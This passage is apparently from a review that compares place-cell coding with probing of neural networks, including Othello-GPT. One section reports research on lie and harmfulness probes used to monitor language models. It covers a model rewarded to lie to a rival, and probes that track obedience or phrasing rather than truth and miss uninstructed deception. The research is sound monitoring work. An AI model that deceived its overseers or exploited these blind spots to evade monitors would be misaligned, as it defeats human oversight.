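All these tests assume that the cells' latent variable is the rat's path through space. Haefner and colleagues find this at least as plausible as the assumption that V1 represents orientation, but they point to evidence that CA1 represents something more general than location. They are unsure whether the result would hold if the latent variable were defined more broadly.

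In the corridor, a rat that has learned to alternate may be just as sure that it is on a left-bound run at the end of a theta cycle as at the start. If the cells carried a posterior over the run's destination, its uncertainty would not grow within the cycle, so a population code would not require total firing to fall. A variable left out of the analysis could also add variability. If it changed between cycles and altered which cells fired, decoding only location would produce an apparent jump in the rat's path.

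Ujfalussy and Orbán checked whether the rats used a different map for each of two alternating tasks, searching at random and returning to a remembered well. Most cells had the same spatial tuning in both tasks, and the extra variability did not differ consistently between them. Switching between two maps is therefore an unlikely explanation for that variability. Variables that change within a task, such as the route the rat took to its current position, could still explain it.

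### Remapping as a guess about context

Remapping raises the question of what counts as a change of context. A new coat of paint might rearrange place fields in one experiment but not in another. Sanders, Wilson and Gershman (2020), in *Hippocampal remapping as hidden state inference*, argue that researchers have never defined "context change" precisely, and that remapping reflects the animal's beliefs about a hidden state of its environment rather than properties it can observe.

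Bayes' rule shows how the same change could have different effects. Suppose two rats return to a familiar room and find the walls a new shade of grey. Each starts with a 10% prior probability of being in a new room, and a new room would have walls of this shade with a probability of 0.1. The first rat has seen the familiar room's walls change often, so its internal model gives this shade a probability of 0.2 there. Its posterior probability of being in a new room is:

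0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 5%

The second rat has only seen white walls in the familiar room, and gives the new shade a probability of 0.001 there. Its posterior probability of being in a new room is about 92%. We expect the second rat's place cells to remap and the first rat's to stay much the same. An experimenter who used the shade of the walls as s would find no consistent relationship between s and remapping.

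The clone-structured model makes this inference without a separate mechanism. After learning several rooms, it has a different set of clones for each, so the probability of being in a room is the sum of the probabilities of its clones.

The hippocampus also seems to distinguish contexts that are not places. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* (Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which mice repeatedly chose between two options with uncertain rewards. The mice needed the ventral (lower) hippocampus to base their choices on an inferred hidden state, and neurons there distinguished the two abstract contexts that this strategy requires. A code for location alone would not explain this, although the ventral hippocampus may work differently from the upper part, where the theta study's recordings come from.

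A single population of cells can also represent location and context separately. *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference* describes artificial networks that learned to estimate their position on a circular track while remembering which of two hidden states they were in. The networks represented position and state along perpendicular directions in their activity, so a change in one did not alter the representation of the other. Their activity resembled remapping in the entorhinal cortex, the main source of input to the hippocampus. The training required the networks to track both variables, so the result shows that one network can represent both, but not that it would learn to do so without that requirement.

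### Place-like units from memory and prediction

Other networks have developed units with place fields without being trained to report location. In *Time Makes Space*, Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues (2024) trained a network to reconstruct complete sensory experiences from noisy, incomplete versions. A simulated animal explored a room where each of many sensory signals varied smoothly from place to place. About 10% of the network's internal units were active, and about 80% of these had compact place fields. They scored above 5 on a standard measure of spatial information, while the input signals scored about 0.3.

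When the simulated animal moved to a second room, some units stopped firing, others started firing, and others changed their fields. When it returned to the first room, the original fields came back. Wang and colleagues found that the connections among the internal units changed much more than the connections from the inputs.

In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), Wang, Morris and colleagues trained a network of 2,048 artificial neurons to predict the next sensory observation from incomplete observations and signals about turning and speed. Language models are also trained to predict what comes next, and they too may track hidden causes of their input. After training, 307 of the artificial neurons had place fields. Another 58 resembled grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at many points arranged in a triangular lattice.

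The place-like units were more robust than the grid-like units. Across ten networks with different random starting points, the number of place-like units averaged 299 and barely varied, while the grid-like units averaged 30 with a standard deviation of 19. The grid-like units also depended on a biological constraint that each neuron be either excitatory or inhibitory. Removing this constraint reduced their number from 58 to 3.

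Both studies show that place fields can arise without any input that gives the animal's coordinates. They provide less evidence about whether such units represent location or sensory experience, because nearby places in these simulated rooms produce similar sensations. A unit that responds to a limited range of sensations will therefore usually have a compact field on the map. The two interpretations would predict different responses in a world where similar sensations occurred in distant places, or where one place changed its appearance. Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues predict that rapidly changing sensations will disrupt place fields.

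To produce splitter cells, a network must distinguish moments that have the same sensory input. *Modeling flexible behavior with remapping-based hippocampal sequence learning* presents a model that does this in a simplified version of the alternation task with five external states. When the simulated animal's predictions fail, the model creates two internal versions of the shared state, according to where the animal came from, and uses them to choose where the animal goes next. These versions serve the same function as the two clones of the corridor.

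### The evidence that place cells represent location

Pohl and colleagues treat location in the hippocampus as another mature case of representation, and the evidence is strong. Researchers can infer a rat's position anywhere in the environment from the activity of many place cells. The cells need some visual cues but no particular one, and their fields can persist when sights, smells and sounds change. Stimulating the cells also changes animals' behavior.

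A latent-sequence account predicts the first of these findings. When an animal explores an ordinary room freely, its history of views and movements usually determines its location, so location should be easy to decode from clones. Decoding should be harder in some cases, such as telling identical rooms apart or locating the animal in the middle of a large room with a featureless floor. Raju and colleagues found that the model's fields became larger towards the centre of such rooms, as rats' fields do.

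The model explains invariance to cues less naturally. Each clone belongs to a single observation, so a new view in a familiar place does not automatically activate the old clone. The model can adapt by keeping its learned transitions and relearning which observations go with which clones. With this method, Raju and colleagues' simulated animal could plan shortcuts across the unvisited middle of a new room with a familiar layout, but only after walking around the edge. If a rat's place fields stay put immediately after a cue changes, a code for location explains this more directly, and so would a sequence model that tolerates differences between observations.

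The causal evidence comes from Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*. They trained mice to run along a 2-metre track in virtual reality, stop in a reward zone, wait three seconds and lick at least three times for sugar water. While recording from about 600 neurons, they used light to activate chosen place cells when a mouse reached the middle of the track.

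Activating cells with fields in the reward zone made the mice lick more before they reached it, though an average of only about 15 of these cells responded to the light. Activating cells with fields near the start of the track made mice run past the reward zone more often than activating the reward-zone cells did. In control sessions, Robinson and colleagues activated a larger number of neurons that were not place cells, and licking did not increase.

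These mice behaved as if they were somewhere else, which is consistent with place cells signalling the animal's location to the rest of the brain. It is also consistent with the cells signalling something about the trial, because a mouse's location on this track is closely tied to its stage in the trial. Cells with fields in the reward zone could represent the place to lick, the approaching end of the run or an expected reward, and cells with fields near the start could represent the beginning of the run. A latent-sequence account predicts the same behaviour, since activating the clones for the end of the sequence should make the animal act as it does at the end. It could also explain why the start-zone cells affected behaviour after the light had gone off, because each belief in the sequence depends on the one before. A location estimate that the mouse updates from its own movement would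 have a similar lasting effect.

A sharper test would be to activate only the cells that normally fire in mid-corridor on left-bound runs, while a rat is there on a right-bound run. If the rest of the brain uses these cells only to determine location, the rat should still turn right, because their activity indicates the place where it already is. If the cells represent a position in a learned sequence, the rat should turn left more often.

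## What a probe's accuracy shows about a network

Artificial networks allow controls that would be very hard to run in a rat, but a probe, like a map of place fields, depends on a variable that a person chose to label. Its target is therefore always a stimulus parameter, s. If nobody has labelled the network's own latent variable, z, no probe will detect it.

Suppose a researcher labels the words in some sentences as nouns, verbs and so on, and trains a probe that predicts these labels from a language model's activity with 97% accuracy. The network may have a variable for part of speech. But the probe might have learned to work out the labels itself, the words alone might be enough to predict them, or the network might never use the information. Researchers have devised a control for each of these alternative explanations.

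### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe with enough flexibility and training data can memorise a label for each word. For example, it can learn to label the vector for "dog" as a noun, whether or not the network distinguishes nouns from verbs.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring a probe's "selectivity", which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. In their part-of-speech experiment, the real task was to predict which of 45 tags a word had. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so "dog" might always have tag 17. The network cannot have learned these random tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them.

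Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language network from 2018:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the random one. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may simply make the word itself easier to identify.

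*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but criticises the use of random word tags as one. A random tag depends only on the word, whereas the part of speech of a word like "run" also depends on the sentence. The best model for the control task therefore relies purely on memorisation, while the best model for the real task does not. Selectivity shows how much a probe could memorise, but only indirectly shows how much memorisation contributed to its score.

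### Answers that the input gives away

Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe trained to predict part of speech can score well from the word alone. To account for this, researchers often train a second probe on a baseline, such as the vector a network assigns to each word before it uses context, and compare the two scores.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain how that comparison can mislead. Imagine a layer that keeps the part of speech of ambiguous words and discards it for all the others. Because ambiguous words are fairly rare, a probe on this layer would do worse than a probe on the baseline, even though the layer contains exactly what the baseline lacks. Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

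gain = performance(baseline and activity) − performance(baseline alone)

This resembles the conditional sensitivity of the neuron that copied the colour of apples, with word identity in place of colour. But a network's processing adds no information to its input either, so in principle the whole input already reveals everything that the activity does. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, though it is of little use to a reader. Hewitt and colleagues therefore count only the information that a chosen family of simple probes can extract.

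In ELMo, the first layer had 0.20 bits of information about part of speech beyond the baseline under the ordinary comparison, and the second layer had 0.16. Under conditional probing, the first had 0.22 and the second 0.20. Much of the apparent decline came from the second layer losing information that the word alone already supplied. Conditional probing also showed that information from context persists deeper into RoBERTa, a transformer, than earlier comparisons had suggested.

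### Information that the network does not use

A network may carry information that has no effect on its output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests for this by removing a property from the activity and checking how the network's predictions change.

A later paper, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), sets out the steps of amnesic probing. Researchers first check that a probe can decode a property, such as part of speech, from the network's activity. They then remove the property and measure whether the network gets worse at predicting the next word. Because almost any damage might hurt the predictions, they also remove the same amount of random information for comparison. Finally, they add the property back and check whether performance recovers. Mean projection and LEACE are newer ways to remove a property and should remove less unrelated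 information than the original method.

Amnesic probing has the same weakness as stimulating the colour neuron. Removing part of a network's activity can show that the network uses something in that part, but a researcher could still misidentify what it represents.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Even with these controls, it is hard to say whether a particular score is high. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with two reference points. The score is usually R², the share of the target's variance that a probe predicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The floor is the best R² possible from a set of simple inputs that the researcher declares in advance. The ceiling is the best R² possible from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that the probe recovers is:

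U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small transformers to do meta-analysis, which means combining the results of several studies into one estimate. The input includes each study's result and margin of uncertainty, but not how much the studies' true effects differ. To weight the studies properly, the network has to infer this amount from how much the results disagree.

The probe's target was the logarithm of the studies' total weight. The floor used only the reported uncertainties, while the ceiling also used the results. Garg then tested the network on shifted data, in which the studies were much noisier relative to the true differences between them:

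| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| U | 0.63 / 0.81 = 0.78 | 0.31 / 0.38 = 0.82 |

The share of the headroom that the probe recovered did not fall, even though the raw score fell by more than a third and the error in the network's own predictions rose twelvefold. The lower score therefore does not show that the network's representation had broken down. The noisier results contained less information about the hidden differences, so no network could have inferred as much from them. Conditional probing alone would not have shown this, because its gain roughly halved, from 0.58 to 0.31.

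Headroom can disappear because the target stops depending on the hidden quantity, which raises the floor, or because the input stops carrying information about that quantity, which lowers the ceiling. In the shifted data, most of the lost headroom came from the lower ceiling.

Probes with very different raw scores can also recover similar shares of the headroom. Garg probed scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in individual cells, for a quantity that depends partly on how much a gene's activity varies between cells. The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset, where the floor was 0.60, and 0.57 on another, where the floor was 0.13. It recovered 57% of the headroom in the first dataset and 52% in the second.

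The ceiling is less useful for brains, because neurons can carry information that the experimenters did not measure. It was therefore not an upper limit when Garg applied the method to recordings from an animal's somatosensory cortex, which receives signals about the body.

A high U shows that the activity makes more of the target available than the declared simple inputs do. The target still may not be the network's own variable, because the network may have inferred something else that is correlated with the target and missing from the floor, just as colour could be missing from the analysis of apples.

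### Published probes for places, truth and users

Garg also calculated floors for several well-known claims about language models, using only the models' input text. The floors came from counting short sequences of letters in place names, and from counting both letter sequences and words in statements and conversations. Since nobody can calculate the true ceiling for such tasks, Garg set it to 1, which makes any positive U too low. A better method of predicting from text could raise the floors, so the shares are only approximate.

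Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had reported that Llama-2, a family of language models, represents the coordinates of named places. The scores below are for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters:

| Places | Floor from spelling | Probe R² (7B / 70B) | U (7B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |

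Spelling alone predicts a place's location surprisingly well, partly because some of the names include a state, a borough or a number. The claim holds for the world and the United States, where the probes closed most of the gap between the spelling-only score and a perfect one, but not for New York City. There, the larger model's score was within the margin of error of the spelling-only score, and the smaller model's was below the spelling-only score.

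Samuel Marks and Tegmark reported that language models have a direction in their activity for whether a statement is true. Two of their datasets contained statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. A classifier given only the text predicted the labels in these datasets with 99% and 97% accuracy, so a high probe score on either is weak evidence of such a direction. But when Garg trained the text-only classifier on both number datasets and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 49%, no better than chance. The published probes, trained and tested in the same way, scored 97%, which the text alone cannot explain.

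The probes did not always transfer so well. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on "larger than" statements scored 7% on "smaller than" statements, where random guessing would score 50%. This would happen if the probe tracked, for example, whether the first number is bigger, which is the case in true "larger than" statements and false "smaller than" statements. Training on both datasets breaks the correlation between that variable and truth.

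The claim about users fared worst. Yida Chen and colleagues had trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activity of Llama-2-Chat:

| Attribute | Text-only floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% |
| Education | 97% | 96% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% |

All four probe scores were within the floor's margin of error. The "users" were language models playing people with the chosen attributes, and their conversations contained many clues to those attributes, some of them stylistic. When Garg trained the text-only classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy on gender was only 76%. The probed model may still represent its users' attributes, but probing it on these conversations cannot show that it does. Garg's results for a network trained on the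 board game Othello were mixed and depended on how the researchers labelled the discs.

### Naming a neuron from its strongest responses

Researchers can also start from a single unit, find the inputs that activate it most, and name it to fit them. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was an early warning about this method. It examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language network then in wide use. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most asked about the meanings of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they described events on particular dates, and in novels, they described people taking things out of bags and pockets.

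In a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, two annotators looked at the ten sentences from a single dataset that most activated each of 25 neurons. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, but they agreed on a pattern in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. Across the four datasets in the study, however, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. Random directions in the network's activity showed patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of cases.

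Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the illusion to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activity. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, and a different dataset will give a different group. As with the grating experiments in V1, a pattern found in the chosen inputs may not describe how the neuron responds to others.

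More recent work tests whether a proposed name fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pets. It is active for photographs of two dogs and a cat, and inactive for a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Three common measures rate the possible names differently:

| Proposed name | Active images that fit the name | Fitting images that activate the neuron | Overlap |
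|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first measure, which is equivalent to the common practice of showing people a neuron's strongest examples and asking whether a name fits them, gives the same score to "pet" and "animal". The second gives the same score to "pet", "dog" and "cat". Overlap, which divides the number of images that both activate the neuron and fit the name by the number that do either, gives a perfect score only to "pet".

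Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general tests. They randomly deleted half of a unit's correct labels, to imitate a name that is too narrow, or added extra labels, to imitate one that is too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1 score and the area under the precision–recall curve.

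They describe passing as necessary but not sufficient. If all three pets had been photographed indoors and all the other animals outdoors, the name "indoors" would get a perfect score on every measure in the table. A good measure can reject a name that is too broad or too narrow, but separating two names that fit the same photographs requires different photographs.

### Probes for truth, deception and harmfulness

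The choice of examples matters when developers use probes to monitor a model. A probe for lying should respond to lies even in circumstances its training data did not cover.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested published probes on language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its normal role as an assistant. Their scores are AUROCs, which measure how often a probe ranks a true answer above a false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the ranking is exactly backwards.

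They first compared true answers that the model gave as an assistant with false answers that it gave in character. A probe can pass this test by detecting the instruction to play a character. They therefore also placed both kinds of answer after the same instruction. In a separate test, they made truth conflict with obedience. One question asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, above "[11]", which is wrong but obedient. The results for Llama 3.3 70B include these probes:

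| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instruction | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

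The first column suggests that all five probes detect lies fairly well, but the last shows that four of them usually scored false answers that followed instructions above true answers that did not. In most of their training data, the true answers were probably also the answers the model was supposed to give.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe partly on questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so that truth and obedience conflicted. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, and its 0.976 on the characters is better evidence. Other correlated variables probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same instruction to play a character.

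A probe that tracks the wrong variable can also make it look as though a model has lost or hidden the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) rewarded a model for telling a secret digit, 0 or 1, to an ally and giving the opposite digit to a rival. With an ally, the true digit and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn to track either one. The two always differ with a rival, so a probe that tracks the rewarded answer would output the wrong digit even if the model still represented the true one.

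The trained model lied to the rival every time. In these conversations, the probe trained with allies scored 0.006 at reading the true digit from the model's last layer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activity, so the activity still contained the true digit. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt states the digit, it may have read only a stored copy. Adding its direction to the model's activity made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested, so the probe's perfect score did not translate into effective control over the model's answers.

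Probes for harmful requests have similar problems. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. On harmful requests from other datasets, the probes' accuracy fell below 50%, and in one case to zero.

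Wang and colleagues then made the harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a request for instructions. The probes flagged most of the edited requests as harmful, classifying only 8% to 37% correctly. When the researchers rephrased the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes were responding largely to phrasing and vocabulary, since they also flagged 40% to 80% of safe questions that contained alarming words, such as one about how to "kill" a computer process.

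### Using probes to monitor models

A probe can be useful without identifying a model's own variable. If obedience or phrasing reliably accompanied the behaviour a developer wanted to catch, a probe that detected either one could still select conversations for a person to check. But the correlation has to hold in the conversations being monitored, and good results on familiar examples do not establish that.

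*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for lie detectors on two Llama models. Most of the deceptive replies came from models that researchers had instructed to deceive. Scores ranged from only 0.53 to 0.72 on replies in which a model deceived without being instructed to. The overall figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the detectors catch uninstructed deception, which a monitor would most need to catch.

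A probe named "deception" may also cover only some kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared probes built from different descriptions, such as evasion, forgery and white lies, and found that their scores fell into five clusters. A probe built from one description might therefore miss behaviour that a probe built from another would catch.

Probes need a separate test for false alarms. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran two published deception probes only on honest examples that shared surface features with deceptive ones, so every alarm was an error. They also argue that the evidence should match the claim. An alarm that correlates with deceptive replies might justify a closer look, but claiming that a mechanism inside the model produced the deception requires causal evidence.

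Testing a probe on held-out data in the ordinary way may not show which variable it tracks. In one of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes correctly classified every held-out conversation with an ally, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with a rival. One was trained on that version of the prompt and the other on a different version. A developer who retrained the probe after each change to a model could mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model. Jayabahu recommends reporting the scores of a fixed probe alongside those of retrained ones.

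The most direct remedy is to train and test probes on examples where truth conflicts with obedience, likelihood and whatever else usually accompanies it. A probe meant to monitor a model for deception therefore needs labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which developers may not have if nobody has caught it doing so. They can instruct the model to lie instead, but the results for uninstructed deception suggest that a probe trained on those lies may miss deception that the model wasn't told to carry out.

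## A network trained on Othello: black and white, or mine and yours

A short program can correctly label every square of a board game after every move, whereas it is hard to label every case in which a model deceives someone. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Black moves first. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the player then flips the trapped discs. Discs can change colour many times but never leave their squares.

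In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token named the square where a player had placed a disc. The network received no information about the board, the colours or the rules, and was trained only to predict the next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on games not in that data was still only 0.02%.

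Here the input o is the list of moves, and the activity r is a vector of 512 numbers for each move at each layer. The obvious stimulus parameter s is the colour of the disc on each square, which anyone who knows the rules can calculate from the moves. The network may still have a different latent variable z.

### From a nonlinear code to a linear one

Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Their best linear probe was right 79.6% of the time, not much better than the 73.3% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer reached 98.3%, against about 75% on an untrained network. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

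Looking at single units, as neuroscientists often do, led to a different answer. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a weekend project in which some neurons were active on every other move. One neuron in the fifth layer seemed to respond to a white disc on one square and a black disc on the next when black was to move, and to the opposite colours when white was to move. In both cases, the first disc belonged to the opponent and the second to the player about to move.

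Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. They compared probes at every layer:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
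| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The result settled a disagreement. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was calculating the board from an underlying linear code, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had thought the code was truly nonlinear.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own network and found almost the same gap, with 75.8% for black and white and 99.5% for mine and yours. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

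### Why a linear probe fails on black and white

Consider one occupied square. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is the product m × p:

| Turn (p) | Owner (m) | Colour (m × p) |
|---|---|---|
| Black, +1 | Mine, +1 | Black, +1 |
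| Black, +1 | Yours, −1 | White, −1 |
| White, −1 | Mine, +1 | White, −1 |
| White, −1 | Yours, −1 | Black, +1 |

If the network stores m and p, a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, am + bp + d, and output "black" when the sum is positive. The first and last rows are both black, so their sums must both be positive. Adding them cancels m and p and leaves 2d, so d must be positive. The two middle rows are white, so their sums must both be negative. These also add up to 2d, so d must be negative. No choice of a, b and d satisfies both conditions.

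A nonlinear probe can get every row right by computing |m + p| − 1, which is +1 when the two signs match and −1 when they differ. This takes only two hidden units. Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probe did something like this, in which case the probe, rather than the network, computed the colours.

The same reasoning roughly accounts for the 75%. The board gains one disc per move, so an average of about 46% of the squares are empty over a whole game, and a linear probe can identify those easily. Neither m nor p predicts colour on its own, so a probe trained in the standard way would be right on only about half of the other 54%, for a total of 46% + 27% = 73%.

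The measured accuracies, not this arithmetic, favour one labelling over the other. Since m is also colour times p, a network that stored colour and turn would produce the reverse pattern, with linear probes succeeding on black and white and failing on mine and yours.

The rules of the game suggest why training would lead to this code. If we swap the colour of every disc and whose turn it is, the legal moves stay the same. A network that stores each disc as mine or yours therefore needs only one set of rules for finding legal moves, rather than the separate sets for black and white that it would need if it stored colours.

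Further evidence comes from how the network gathers information from earlier moves, using eight attention heads in each layer. Nanda and colleagues found that some heads attended only to moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's. These heads switched between odd-numbered and even-numbered moves as the turn changed, so they did not follow one colour. In the network that Hazineh and colleagues trained, nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers were of these two kinds.

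### What successful edits show

Both groups also edited the board encoded in the network's activity to check whether the network uses it. Li and colleagues adjusted the activity step by step until their nonlinear probe decoded a different disc on one square. Nanda and colleagues simply added a vector to the activity at every layer, using their probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square.

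They tested 1,000 positions. If the altered board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing. The average numbers of errors were:

| Edit | Changing a disc's colour | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Nonlinear | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Linear | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues' edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. This is strong evidence that the network's predictions depend on something very like a board.

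The success of these edits is much weaker evidence about which labels are right. Suppose it is black's turn, and a researcher edits a disc from white to black. Under the other labelling, the same edit changes the disc from "yours" to "mine". Both labellings describe the same altered board, with the same legal moves, so the edit must either succeed under both or fail under both. The results are consistent with this, since the nonlinear edit relied on a black-and-white probe and worked almost as well as the linear one. Stimulating the neuron that copied the colour of apples had the same limitation.

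To tell the labellings apart, a researcher has to compare turns. Suppose a disc stays black for several moves. Activity along a direction that represents the disc's colour should stay the same, while activity along a direction that represents ownership should reverse after every move.

Nanda trained one linear probe on black's turns and another on white's. Each was nearly perfect on the turns it was trained for, and their directions were almost exact opposites. With its output reversed, the probe for black's turns also worked reasonably well on white's turns, although it made more mistakes in the corners. The later linear edits by Nanda and colleagues also suggest that the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", because they used vectors from probes trained on both players' turns together. A fixed vector for "mine" can be used on every turn, but the color of the disc it adds would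 alternate between turns.

Editing also showed that probes could sometimes read the board where the network apparently did not use it. Hazineh and colleagues found that edits in the last two layers did not change the predicted moves, although probes were about as accurate there as at any other layer. They suggest that the network finishes computing the board in its middle layers and chooses moves from that version. In one-layer networks, linear probes could also read the board, but editing it did not change the predictions in the expected way. The smallest of these networks still chose legal moves about 95% of the time, so it must have relied on something other than the board the probes read.

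### Deleting the board and discounting the moves

A network might hold several copies of the board, and a probe might find only one of them. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They deleted the two directions that their linear probe used for each square, then trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%.

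Training a new probe after the deletion is essential because the old one would fail even if another copy of the information remained. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction does not test whether that direction is necessary, and reports pretrained models in which the quantity of interest remained after the deletion.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has only one representation of the board. The score of 33% matches random guessing among three labels, but it is oddly low, because a probe that ignored the activity and always answered "empty" would be right about 46% of the time, unless the score gave the three labels equal weight. The new probe was also linear, so the test could have missed a second representation encoded nonlinearly.

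The list of moves already reveals a good deal about the board, so Garg built a floor from disc placements. For each square, it included whether anyone had played there, which player had done so and how many moves ago, but it left out all the flips. Garg then measured how much a linear probe gained from the network's activity:

| Information given to the probe | Black, white, empty | Mine, yours, empty |
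|---|---|---|
| Disc placements | 0.768 | 0.808 |
| Disc placements and activity | 0.767 | 0.989 |
| Gain | −0.001 | 0.180 |

Garg calculated the gains before rounding. The activity added nothing that a linear probe could use for black and white, but it supplied most of the missing 0.192 for mine and yours. The difference has to come from flips, which are the hard part of the game because one move can change discs in several directions and on the far side of the board.

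A nonlinear probe for black and white reached an accuracy of 0.89, against 0.80 for the best predictor that used placements but ignored flips. The activity therefore contains information about flipped colours, but a probe needs further computation to extract it. Garg trained these probes on far fewer positions than the original studies used, so the probes' accuracies are probably underestimates.

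### Structure that a list of squares leaves out

An ordinary linear probe for the board has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Nothing in the probe connects "mine on D3" with "mine on D4", or with "yours on D3". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that has to build all 192 from shared parts:

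score for label c on square s = rₛᵀ B f_c

Here rₛ is a vector for the square, f_c is a vector for the label, and B is a table of numbers that the probe calculates from the network's activity. The vectors are the same in every game, while B changes with the position and records which label goes with which square.

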